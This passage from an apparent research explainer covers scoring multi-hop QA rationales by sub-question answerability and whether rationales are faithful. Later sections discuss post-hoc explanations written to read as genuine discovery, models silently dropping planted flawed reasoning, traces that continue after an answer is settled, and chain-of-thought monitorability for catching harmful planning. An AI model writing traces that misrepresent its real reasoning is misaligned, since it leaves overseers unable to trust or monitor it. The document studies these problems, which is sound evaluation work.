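The first part rewards an explanation that helps an observer who also sees the question predict the model's answer. The second penalises one that gives the answer away without the question, and α sets the balance between them. They also used a version with logarithms, which allowed a more direct training method. With that version, one model's leakage on everyday questions fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, and its LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but only one change in LAS was statistically significant across four comparisons with this method. The version without logarithms made training unstable, and the same model's LAS fell to −9.2.

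That penalty wouldn't work unchanged for sub-questions, because a good rationale should let a reader work out the main answer. Penalising length or copying is more promising, but a length penalty favours the bare list of answers, and a copying penalty favours passages that the model has reworded just enough to avoid the eight-word count. A penalty for answering decoys would discourage wholesale copying, whether verbatim or reworded, provided the model can't learn which facts the decoys usually cover.

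A model may also learn to write for one particular reader. Hase and colleagues warn that training an explainer and an observer together may widen the gap between how models and people understand explanations. Developers who use the score as a reward should therefore keep a different reader and a fresh set of decoys for the final evaluation. They should also have people read some of the highest-scoring rationales.

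## Comparing the score with final-answer accuracy

A model's answer can be right or wrong, and its rationale can answer every sub-question or fail at least one. All four combinations can occur with the Comic Book Girl 19 question:

| Main answer | Sub-questions the rationale answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | both | StepER's response |
| Right | neither | The invented one about art studies in the south of France |
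| Wrong | both | "Her degree is from the Savannah College of Art and Design. It has campuses in Savannah, Atlanta, Hong Kong and Lacoste, France. So the answer is: Hong Kong" |
| Wrong | only the first | Vanilla-KD's response |

RI separates the two cases with right answers, but Lee and colleagues report no equivalent for wrong answers, so readers can't tell from their figures how often a rationale contains every needed fact and still ends in a wrong answer. An evaluator who has a verdict for each question can publish the number of responses in each row.

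### All the facts and a wrong answer

Models make mistakes like the one in the Hong Kong response. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes wrong answers to scientific multi-hop questions even when the retrieved text contained the right evidence. The model chose the wrong entity from the text, merged several entities, or answered too vaguely.

Models also fail to combine facts they can supply separately. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models answered both sub-questions correctly but missed the main question in up to 18% of cases. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models answered nearly all the single-fact questions behind 20 two-step chains but got only 11 or 12 of the chains right when first asked. They typically stopped a step early, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of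 Hamlet's country.

Failures seem rarer when the model is given the intermediate answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) retested 18 groups of maths problems where a model had solved the parts but not the whole. A different model, Qwen3-8B, received the answer to every part and solved the whole problem at least once in eight attempts in 16 of the groups. In one of the other two, it solved both parts every time on its own but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem, even with both answers supplied.

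In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models to write their own rationales, naming the type of question and the relevant fact, before answering. One dataset included questions about who else employed a man while he worked at a certain university. On this dataset, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote a correct rationale and then a wrong answer for 51.8% of the questions.

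That figure needs some caution. The model named the right question type only 39% of the time, so a trace must have counted as correct just for citing the right fact. Bhambri and colleagues also report a rate of about 95% for another dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 34% accuracy on it. Their results are decent evidence that the problem exists, but they don't establish how common it is.

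### Two reversals in the StepER results

Some of the StepER paper's models rank differently on the two measures. IRCoT 70B, the teacher, is 1.06 points ahead of StepER, its student, on accuracy but 1.65 points behind on SQA. Vanilla-KD is 1.95 points ahead of IRCoT 8B on accuracy but 3.75 points behind on SQA. With only about 1,000 questions, gaps this small could be due to which questions were in the set, so the teacher may not actually answer better than its student or explain worse.

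One can work out rough error estimates from the published figures. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that share is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each of these accuracies is about 1.6 points. If the two models are tested on separate questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 2.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 points.

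The margin for SQA also depends on how many rationales got half marks. The paper doesn't give this number, so the table below assumes there were none, which gives the largest possible margin. For RI, *n* is the number of right answers, a little over 500 for both StepER and Vanilla-KD.

| Comparison | Measure | Lead (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT 70B over StepER | accuracy | 1.06 | ±4.3 |
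| StepER over IRCoT 70B | SQA | 1.65 | at most ±4.0 |
| Vanilla-KD over IRCoT 8B | accuracy | 1.95 | ±4.4 |
| IRCoT 8B over Vanilla-KD | SQA | 3.75 | at most ±4.2 |
| StepER over Vanilla-KD | SQA | 9.05 | at most ±4.1 |
| StepER over Vanilla-KD | RI | 6.9 | ±4.4 |

The reversal between StepER and its teacher could easily be noise on both measures. StepER leads the teacher by 1.9 points on RI, but the margin of error is 3.9, so the results don't establish that StepER explains better than the model it learned from.

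The other reversal is harder to dismiss. Vanilla-KD's lead in accuracy is well within the margin, but IRCoT 8B's lead in SQA is about as large as its margin. If half marks were as common as they could be, the SQA margin would shrink to 2.0 points and the lead would exceed it. IRCoT 8B also leads on RI by 5.0 points, more than the margin of 4.6. So Vanilla-KD's rationales are probably somewhat worse than the untrained model's, and its answers may be no better.

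StepER's leads over Vanilla-KD are well outside the margins on both SQA and RI, so chance is an unlikely explanation for them.

#### Comparing models question by question

All the models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others. A paired test takes this into account, unlike these margins, and is normally more sensitive.

McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two models' accuracy, and it uses only the questions that exactly one of them got right. Vanilla-KD had about 20 more right answers than IRCoT 8B. If there were 100 such questions, the split would be 60 to 40, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If there were 300, the split would be 160 to 140, and that figure would rise to about 27%. The published averages are the same in either case, so the test requires the results for each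 question.

For SQA, one can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of the average difference. This requires no data beyond GPT-4o's verdicts.

A paired comparison in physics gave a clear result from few items. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had seven judge models look for errors in 82 solutions with wrong final answers. The judges saw each solution once with the true reference answer and once with the solution's own wrong answer labelled as correct. They flagged errors 66 percentage points less often when the wrong answer was labelled as correct (95% interval 60 to 71).

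Their results also raise a doubt about RI. Giving the judges the reference answer raised their detection of faulty solutions with wrong final answers by 30 points. Detection of faulty solutions with right final answers showed no sign of improvement, changing by −8 points (interval −20 to +3). In the StepER test, GPT-4o also sees the reference answer to the main question. If a matching final answer makes GPT-4o more likely to pass a rationale, the published RI values are too high.

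### What the first sub-question adds

SQA partly repeats accuracy because the second sub-question has the same reference answer as the main question. The estimate below of how much SQA adds beyond accuracy is an inference from the published averages, not a result that Lee and colleagues report.

Suppose that the second sub-question is answerable about as often as the main answer is right. SQA is the average of the two sub-questions' rates, so:

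share answering the first sub-question ≈ 2 × SQA − accuracy

For StepER, this is 2 × 72.00 − 55.70 = 88.3%. If every rationale with a right main answer also passes the second sub-question, RI is the share of those rationales that pass the first. The rate for rationales with wrong main answers can then be calculated from the overall rate.

| Model | First sub-question, all responses | When the main answer is right | When it is wrong |
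|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT 70B | 83.9% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| IRCoT 8B | 85.1% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| Vanilla-KD | 75.6% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| StepER | 88.3% | 87.9% | 88.8% |

By this estimate, StepER identifies the bridge entity about equally often whether its final answer is right or wrong. Most of its mistakes would then come after that step, as Vanilla-KD's mistake does in the Comic Book Girl 19 example. The result on the first sub-question would also barely help predict whether StepER got the main question right.

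The estimate also helps explain the gaps in SQA. StepER leads Vanilla-KD by 12.7 points on the first sub-question and by 5.4 on final-answer accuracy, and half of each lead contributes to its 9.05-point lead in SQA. About 6.4 of those points come from naming the bridge entity more often, and the other 2.7 reflect its higher final-answer accuracy.

IRCoT 8B leads Vanilla-KD by about 9.5 points on the first sub-question, compared with 3.75 points in SQA. If a direct count confirmed the 9.5-point lead, it would be far outside the margin of about 3.5 points and would considerably strengthen the evidence that training on complete rationales harmed Vanilla-KD's explanations.

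#### How the assumption could fail

The pass rate on the second sub-question may not track accuracy closely. The Hong Kong response answers that sub-question but gets the main question wrong, so a model that often makes this mistake would have a lower rate on the first sub-question than the formula gives. That rate would be higher than the formula gives if a strict judge fails correct answers that the rationale never connects to the college. The text matching used to measure accuracy can also mark correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct.

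An error in the assumption shifts the estimate by the same number of points. If StepER's rationales answered the second sub-question at a rate 5 points above StepER's accuracy, the estimated rate for the first would fall from 88.3% to 83.3%. The separate estimates for right and wrong main answers are more sensitive to such an error. If all the extra passes came from responses with wrong main answers, the rate for those responses would fall from 88.8% to about 77%, well below the 87.9% for responses with right answers.

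The comparison between StepER and Vanilla-KD should be more reliable. The gap would disappear only if the assumption's error were about 13 points larger for one model than for the other.

### How often right answers have flawed rationales

Measured by RI, about 12% of StepER's correct answers have a rationale from which at least one sub-question can't be answered. Other studies have found flawed rationales behind about 1% to 81% of correct answers, depending on the model, the questions and what counts as a flaw.

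In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 answer yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the dataset presented in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* The model got 59% right, but GPT-4 judged only 19% of those right answers to have valid rationales. GPT-4 checked the rationales against the dataset's supporting facts, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on 100 rationales (kappa 0.62).

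Guessing accounts for much of this result. A model that knew the answer to 18% of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest would also score 59%, and only about 31% of its right answers would come from knowledge. Even if the rationales for those answers were all perfect, more than two-thirds of its right answers would lack a sound rationale. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on a question that asks for a European city, so the 19% is weak evidence about HotpotQA or current models.

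*ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models with at most 8 billion parameters. Three experts looked for the first error in each of 2,421 rationales for commonsense questions. Averaged over four datasets, 17.9% of responses had a right answer but at least one error in the reasoning. If that is a share of all responses, as the paper's wording suggests, then about 30% of the right answers had flawed reasoning.

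Their standard is stricter than the sub-question test. One model, given a question about a hunter who could hear every motion in the woods, wrote that being still would make movements harder to hear. This is wrong, but sub-questions about the correct option wouldn't reveal it. The most common errors were false or unverifiable claims, which the sub-question test doesn't always catch.

Molfese and colleagues also found that checking the reasoning changes how models compare. They had o1-mini, an OpenAI model, mark new responses from the same seven models, first on the answer alone and then on both the answer and the reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 68.3% to 49.7%. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, dropped 25.6 points, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion dropped 13.2. Phi-4-mini rose from fifth place to third, and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters fell from third to fifth.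 When checked against the experts' labels, o1-mini classified 87% of rationales correctly.

#### Longer problems

The rate can also change as problems get harder. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (124 million parameters) on artificial maths problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and some facts about manatees' organs, and asks how many organs a salt marsh has. A program generated the problems, so it could also check every step of the model's working.

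The model learned only from valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. The share of its correct answers with invalid working rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 58.0% over the same range.

Luck may explain some of the rise. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Zeros are common, and a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. When a model solves fewer problems properly, lucky answers make up a larger share of its correct ones.

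The sub-question test would also pass some solutions that fail here. In one problem, the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A solution that adds the wrong one to another quantity is invalid but still gets the right number at that step, so a sub-question asking for that number would be answered correctly. At 23 operations, half of the invalid solutions that reached the right answer had a step with the wrong inputs. Nearly all the others were too garbled for the program to parse.

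#### Flaws that don't matter much

The strongest models tested this way so far seem to reach right answers by bad arguments much less often. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of those 24.

Eight of the others had errors that the model corrected or that it made in an approach it was only exploring. Seven had errors in remarks that the answer didn't need, and seven had calculation or algebra errors that didn't change the requested result. The rate of substantive failures among right answers is 1.3%.

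One of the two failures concerned a mute on a violin's bridge. The model had to say whether a certain resonance frequency would go up or down. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude would fall, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. A sub-question about why the frequency changes would catch this error.

In the other, the model had to count how many values of a physical quantity lie below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so the count was still right. The rationale would pass a sub-question asking how many non-zero values lie below 14, but it should fail one asking for the values themselves.

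Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true number may be higher. The reviewers knew the reference answers, and Yeadon and colleagues concede that this could have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in solutions with right answers. The physicists and a separate review by two language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time. The researchers had also removed multiple-choice and simple recall questions, which made it harder to get a right answer by luck.

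These results suggest reading the failed rationales before worrying about a low RI, since some may have failed only because they left out a fact most readers would know.

### Which measure to use

The choice depends on what someone will do with the model's output:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often the answer is right | Final-answer accuracy |
| How often a right answer comes with the facts behind it | RI |
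| How often the rationale identifies the bridge entity | Score on the first sub-question |
| Where wrong answers go wrong | Each sub-question's score, for wrong answers only |

Accuracy is enough if nobody will read the explanation, for example when a program copies the answer into a database. If people use the explanation to check the answer or learn something, the evaluator also needs at least one of the other measures.

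The last measure helps in deciding which part of a system to improve. When wrong answers tend to have rationales that pass both sub-questions, as in the Hong Kong response, better search won't help much, because the model already has the facts. When the rationales tend to miss the bridge entity, the search or the early steps are a better place to start.

RI should be reported with accuracy because it covers only the questions a model answers correctly, and these differ between models. A model that answers only the easiest tenth of the questions correctly might well have a high RI. IRCoT 8B and IRCoT 70B have the same RI, 86.0%, although the larger model is about 8 points more accurate. Multiplying accuracy by RI gives the share of all questions with both a right answer and a complete rationale. This share is roughly 49% for StepER and IRCoT 70B, 42% for IRCoT 8B and 41% for Vanilla-KD. Both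 reversals nearly disappear on this combined measure.

When ranking models, it is safer to report accuracy and reasoning separately and let readers weigh them. *TRACE* (2026), which scores how well a model argues, found that the two measures ranked models very differently on 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. DeepSeek R1 had the highest accuracy of seven models, 92%, but ranked sixth on reasoning. Its reasoning score of 0.581 was almost the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got only 32% of the problems right. Averaging accuracy and reasoning would hide these differences.

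### Choosing rationales for training

Developers who train a model on another model's rationales also have to choose between these measures when they decide which rationales to keep. Lee and colleagues checked only the final answer and kept rationales for 30,572 of 50,000 sampled HotpotQA questions. If the teacher's RI of 86% also held for the training data, about 4,300 of those rationales would fail a sub-question.

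Adding the sub-question test to the filter would remove most of them, but the test needs reference answers to the sub-questions. SubQA includes none of HotpotQA's training questions. MuSiQue includes sub-answers, so checking its rationales would have taken less work.

In *PATHFINDER*, Maram, Gunaratna and colleagues (2025) used such a filter. They had a large model explore several lines of reasoning for each of 8,000 questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They kept those that reached the right answer, then discarded any missing a reference sub-answer. A judge model removed rationales with unsupported steps or sub-answers. From the remaining rationales for each question, it picked the one with the fewest redundant or irrelevant steps. This left 6,852 questions with one rationale each.

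To see what each filter contributed, they trained Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters on three versions of the data. The figures are the percentages of answers that matched the reference answer exactly:

| Filter | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer, shortest rationale | 71.4 | 28.0 | 39.3 |
| The same, plus all sub-answers present | 71.9 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| The same, plus the judge | 75.0 | 32.1 | 39.7 |

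The sub-answer filter made almost no difference, and the judge added about 3 points on two of the datasets. With 1,000 questions per test, even a 3-point gain is within the margin of error for an unpaired comparison. The judge may have had a larger effect because a rationale can mention every sub-answer and still contain an unsupported step.

Maram and colleagues measured only the trained model's final answers, so these results don't show that the sub-answer filter is useless. A model can learn to answer well from bad rationales. Bhambri and colleagues trained one model on right answers paired with deliberately false traces, and it answered 63.9% of one dataset's questions correctly. The same model trained on correct traces answered 52.9% correctly. A larger model did better with correct traces, scoring 82.0% compared with 79.3% for false ones.

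Training on bad rationales may lower accuracy more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on valid worked solutions and another on solutions that belonged to other problems. On problems as short as those in the training data, the first model got nearly 100% right and the second got 82%. On problems with 20 operations, the first got 83.3% and the second got 16.5%. Developers who test only on familiar questions could therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy.

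Kawabata and Sugawara trained verifiers, models that pick the best of several solutions, and varied how many of the positive training examples had valid rationales. As the share of valid rationales rose, the verifiers became better at picking soundly reasoned solutions but picked correct answers about as often as before.

Another filter needs no reference sub-answers. Llama-2 compared pairs of its own rationales that reached the right answer, and the winners advanced to the next round until one remained. On StrategyQA, a verifier trained on the winners picked the soundly reasoned solution out of five 39% of the time, compared with 30% for a verifier trained on any rationale with a right answer and 20% for guessing. The comparisons can favour longer rationales, so too many rounds might select for length.

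Another option is to look for faulty steps. In Wang, Singh and colleagues' *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several judge models each list the defects they find in a rationale, with step numbers, and then reach a joint verdict. On difficult maths, three copies of an open model together outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 alone, at 8% to 16% of the cost. GPT-5.4 alone also beat Opus by about ten points, so a strong single judge can be an alternative if its terms allow this use. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered rationales, and they scored the judges only on finding the right steps, not on explaining the defects correctly.

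A reasonable procedure is to keep rationales with right answers, apply the sub-question test wherever reference sub-answers exist, and have a judge check the steps of whatever remains. Developers should then measure the trained model's RI and first sub-question score on questions not used in the filtering. They should also compare this model with one trained on the same number of rationales chosen by final answer alone, so that a difference in the amount of data isn't mistaken for an effect of the filter.

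## What a high score shows about whether the reasoning is genuine

A rationale that answers every sub-question looks like a record of real reasoning. The argument for treating it as one has three premises:

1. The rationale contains the answers to the sub-questions.
2. Those answers are the facts that the main question needs.
3. A model that writes down the facts a question needs has used them to reach its answer.

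If all three hold, the reasoning is genuine and the rationale is faithful to it.

The test checks the first premise directly. If the reader is blind and the evaluator has dealt with answer leakage, a high score is good evidence for it.

The second premise is true of the question but may not be true of the model, which could ignore Comic Book Girl 19's college and pick the only European place name in the retrieved passages.

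The third premise doesn't follow from anything the test measures. StepER's rationale scores 1 whether the model worked through the college's locations or reached Lacoste by a shortcut. A better judge or a longer list of sub-questions wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

A high score could still be evidence of genuine reasoning without proving it. Its weight depends on how often a model writes a complete rationale without having used the facts in it:

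odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | facts used) / P(pass | facts not used)

Suppose we start with even odds that a model used the facts in its rationale to reach its answer, and that its rationales pass 90% of the time when it did. If they pass only 20% of the time when it didn't, a pass raises the probability that the reasoning is genuine from 50% to 82%. If they pass 60% of the time when it didn't, a pass raises that probability only to 60%. So to interpret a high score, we need to know how often a model can write a passing rationale for an answer it reached some other way.

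### Explanations written after the answer

The simplest way to find out is to give a model the answer and ask it for an explanation. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 questions that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had got wrong in all eight attempts. With the answer in its prompt, the model wrote reasoning for 28 of the 50 that GPT-5 accepted as coherent and as not revealing that the model had seen the answer.

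Explanations that a model writes when it already has the answer can't be how it found that answer. They may also be hard to recognise as such. Lin and colleagues use explanations of this kind to train models, and in their training prompt they ask for a monologue that reads as a "genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery".

They also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Let z be a piece of reasoning, s(z) the probability that the model gives the reference answer after writing z, and μ the model's overall probability of giving that answer. Then:

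P(z | question, answer) = (s(z) / μ) × P(z | question)

If a model normally has a 10% chance of being right, reasoning that leads to the right answer 90% of the time becomes nine times as likely once the model has seen the answer. But s(z) only measures whether the text leads to the answer, so the sentence "It must be Lacoste, France" would get the same boost. The evidence that the explanations often make sense comes from only 50 GPT-5 verdicts, so the 56% pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

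*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) is less favourable to such explanations, and its questions are closer to those in the sub-question test. It uses MuSiQue and R4C, a set of HotpotQA questions with annotated reasoning steps. Models received the correct answer and had to explain why it was correct. Their explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions the same model could answer unaided. Common faults were missing key facts, flawed reasoning and irrelevant additions.

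Of these, the sub-question test can be expected to catch only the missing facts.

The two results are compatible because matching reference reasoning is a stricter requirement than coherence, and a sound explanation can fail it by taking another route. The questions also differ in how easily the reasoning can be reconstructed from the answer. A model that knows which American art college has a campus in Lacoste can work backwards from "Lacoste, France" to the Savannah College of Art and Design, then write much the same rationale as StepER. Knowing that the answer to the Guns N' Roses question is 1999 helps much less in naming the film.

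Supplying the supporting evidence along with the answer made the explanations substantially better on HotpotQA, but the effects on MuSiQue were weaker and less consistent. StepER has retrieved passages to draw on and SubQA's questions come from HotpotQA, so explanations written after the answer may well pass the published test often.

Telling the model to ignore the answer doesn't stop its explanation from depending on that answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that this instruction reduced the overlap in wording between explanation and answer but increased two less visible kinds of dependence, which showed up in the model's uncertainty as it wrote and in how much the explanation revealed about the answer. An evaluator who checked only for copied words would think the instruction had worked.

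An evaluator can give the same model the question, the passages and the reference answer, have it write an explanation, and score that explanation with the sub-question test. If explanations written this way pass 85% of the time and the model's ordinary rationales pass 88% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence of how the model reached its answer. Lee and colleagues don't report this control.

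StepER writes its rationale before its answer, so the rationale isn't literally an after-the-fact explanation. But a model can determine its answer internally before it finishes writing the rationale, and the order of the text doesn't show whether this happened.

### Changing a fact to see whether the answer follows

To find out whether an answer depends on a rationale, one has to change the rationale and let the model continue. For the Comic Book Girl 19 question, an evaluator could use the invented Maddox Institute of Illustration from the earlier example:

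1. Take the passage about Danika Lee Massey out of the prompt, so that nothing there contradicts the change. Keep the passage about the Savannah College of Art and Design, and add one that gives the Maddox Institute campuses in Cleveland, Ohio, and Ghent, Belgium.
2. Begin the rationale with StepER's own first sentence, which names the Savannah college, and let the model write the rest.
3. Repeat this with the Maddox Institute in that sentence.

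| Answer with the Savannah college | Answer with the Maddox Institute | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lacoste | Ghent | The answer depends on the college named in the text |
| Lacoste | Lacoste | The model ignores the sentence, or remembers where she studied |
| Ghent | Ghent | The model prefers one of the two places for some other reason |

Changing "Lacoste" to "Toulouse" just before the final answer would be easier but less informative, because a model that simply copies the last French town it read would answer "Toulouse", much as Garcia's smaller models repeated a false last line. That would show that the text influences the answer, but not that the model reasons from it. Changing the college forces the model to redo the second step from a new starting point.

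The test needs harmless changes for comparison, such as rewording the first sentence, which shouldn't alter the answer. If 70% of answers follow a changed bridge entity and 5% change after rewording alone, the named entity probably matters in about two-thirds of cases.

The answer "Lacoste" is still ambiguous if the passage about Massey remains in the prompt. A careful model ought to notice that the rationale names the wrong college, and it may then answer "Lacoste" because it read the rationale and rejected it. We can tell from the text only if the model mentions the error.

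#### Planting flawed reasoning

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) made that distinction part of their test. They used 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer. They put this text at the start of the reasoning of the model being tested, as if that model had written it, and let it continue.

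A response counts as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the model's original reasoning and answer agree;
- its reasoning and answer still agree after the insertion, or it explicitly identifies the flaw that made it change course;
- the insertion changes the conclusion of either its reasoning or its answer.

They left out cases where the flawed reasoning supported what the model already believed, because no change would be expected there.

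Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The faithful share ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and by subject from 24% in code to 70% in law. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. For example, a model might begin with the flawed reasoning and then give the right answer without mentioning the flaw, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction.

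Suppose StepER had to continue from a paragraph arguing that the answer was Savannah, but wrote its usual rationale and answered "Lacoste". The new text would pass both sub-questions, but Han and colleagues would count it as unfaithful because the model dropped the earlier argument without saying why.

Accuracy did not predict faithfulness either. Their correlation was 0.09 after controlling for model and task, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. Training seems to matter more. For models already trained on worked examples, adding reinforcement learning lowered the faithful share from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct answers and the right format.

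Under the third condition, the published formula counts a model as unfaithful if it openly points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Most people would call this good behaviour. Failures of the third condition were less common than inconsistencies, so such cases probably don't account for most of the 49.7%, but that figure shouldn't be read as the share of explanations that are false.

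The planted text also came from another model, so the results show whether a model responds coherently to reasoning it didn't write. That is some evidence about how it treats its own reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the original rationale produced the original answer.

#### Disturbing the explanation but not the answer

MATCHA, a method from *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), changes the question instead of the rationale. It adds stray words to the question, or slightly alters the numbers that represent the question inside the model, to search for changes that disrupt the explanation but leave the answer the same.

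In one example, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After the researchers added nonsense text to the problem, including the fragment "amps-bal", the model still answered 16. Its explanation then listed 9 balloons for Joan, 5 for Sally, 2 for "Amps-bal" and 2 for Jessica, which makes 18, and acknowledged that this didn't match its answer. Sub-questions about how many balloons Joan, Sally and Jessica each have would all pass, because the explanation gives those three numbers correctly.

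Jiang and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. After the researchers added words, the models kept the right answer but gave a wrong explanation for between 3.7% and 13.7% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, depending on the model. Changing the models' internal numbers had the same effect on 5.8% to 15.2%. Many of the other answers became wrong. Among the answers that stayed correct after the added words, roughly 6% to 23% had wrong explanations.

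Much of this may not require a clever attack. On one of the maths datasets, randomly chosen words produced wrong explanations for 10.0% of Llama 3's questions, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

The experiment shows that right answers and right explanations don't always occur together. It can't show that models ignore reasoning they write first, because Jiang and colleagues made the models answer before explaining. They chose this order to stop a damaged explanation from changing the answer, but it also guarantees that the written explanation played no part in producing the answer.

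#### Looking for the moment of commitment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine open models as they wrote, using the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. They treated a model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 30% at the end of a step. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text by that point.

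The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over seven sets of reasoning problems. For example, if a five-step rationale states the answer only in its last step, but the model is committed from the third step on, the measures agree on the first, second and fifth steps, or 60%. The 61.9% figure describes agreement about timing, not the share of rationales that are faithful.

Agreement varied widely. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on one set of logic problems, but 4.4% for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion on a set of planning problems. Mismatches occurred even when accuracy was high. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 98.3% of the planning problems right with 32.9% agreement.

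In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the text continued while the probability of the answer hardly changed. They interpret most of these cases as writing that continues after the model's answer is settled. Two experiments support this interpretation. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the rationale off at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

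As Li and colleagues describe the category, though, it requires only a mismatch and a steady probability, so a step could qualify because the text had already stated the answer while the measured probability stayed low. They also tracked only the correct answer, so their method doesn't show when a model commits to a wrong one.

When a model commits to an answer doesn't determine whether its explanation is true. StepER might identify the college and find Lacoste internally before it writes a word, then describe those steps accurately. A model could also guess at the last moment and write the guess down at once, so a well-timed explanation could still be false. But the results show that we can't assume each written step marks the point where the model worked something out.

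None of this was visible from the text. Three language models that read only the rationales mostly agreed with one another, but their classifications differed from those based on the internal measurements in 82% of the cases they inspected. The sub-question test also relies only on the text.

### The case for measuring support anyway

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure something close to support. They explicitly decline to measure faithfulness because, they argue, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Instead, they ask whether a person could reach the model's answer by following the written steps without adding any non-trivial reasoning. They call this coverage and have a model rate it from 0 to 4.

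The Google DeepMind researchers want people to be able to spot a model that is planning something harmful. If a harmful action takes reasoning that the model has to write down, a monitor can find that reasoning. The researchers therefore used problems they thought were too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning, and rated only responses with right answers. The problems came from sources such as the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam.

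| Model | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.89% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.27% |

These scores are average ratings as a percentage of the maximum, not shares of complete rationales. Qwen3's average is 4.73 percentage points short of 100%. About 19% of its rationales would be incomplete if each incomplete one had lost one of its four points, or about 5% if each had scored zero. The integrity rate gives no partial credit, which is one reason these scores look so much higher than StepER's 87.90%.

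Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the rationales, including its own, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar ratings. Emmons and colleagues also deleted steps from good rationales and confirmed that the ratings fell. They provide no list of required steps, so the judge decides what counts as missing, and they acknowledge that a more capable judge may need less spelled out. Sub-questions define more precisely what a rationale must contain, but someone has to write them.

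Their argument makes the third premise hold for some questions. If a model can solve a problem only when it writes, the writing must have contributed to the solution. Support is therefore much more informative on hard problems than on easy ones, where the rationale may not contribute to the answer.

A model's written steps can help it reach an answer without meaning what they appear to mean. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares these steps to the output of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs each number to calculate the next, but the list doesn't explain how it got 42. Another program could add 10 to everything it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads a number back. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the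 written numbers as the actual values would be wrong about all of them.

A model's answers can depend on a text even if the model doesn't take the text to mean what we do. Real rationales are in ordinary English, though, so it would be surprising if "Savannah College of Art and Design" stood for something else. Changing the college and checking whether the model answers "Ghent" tests both dependence and meaning, because "Ghent" is the right answer only if the model takes the college's name to mean what we take it to mean.

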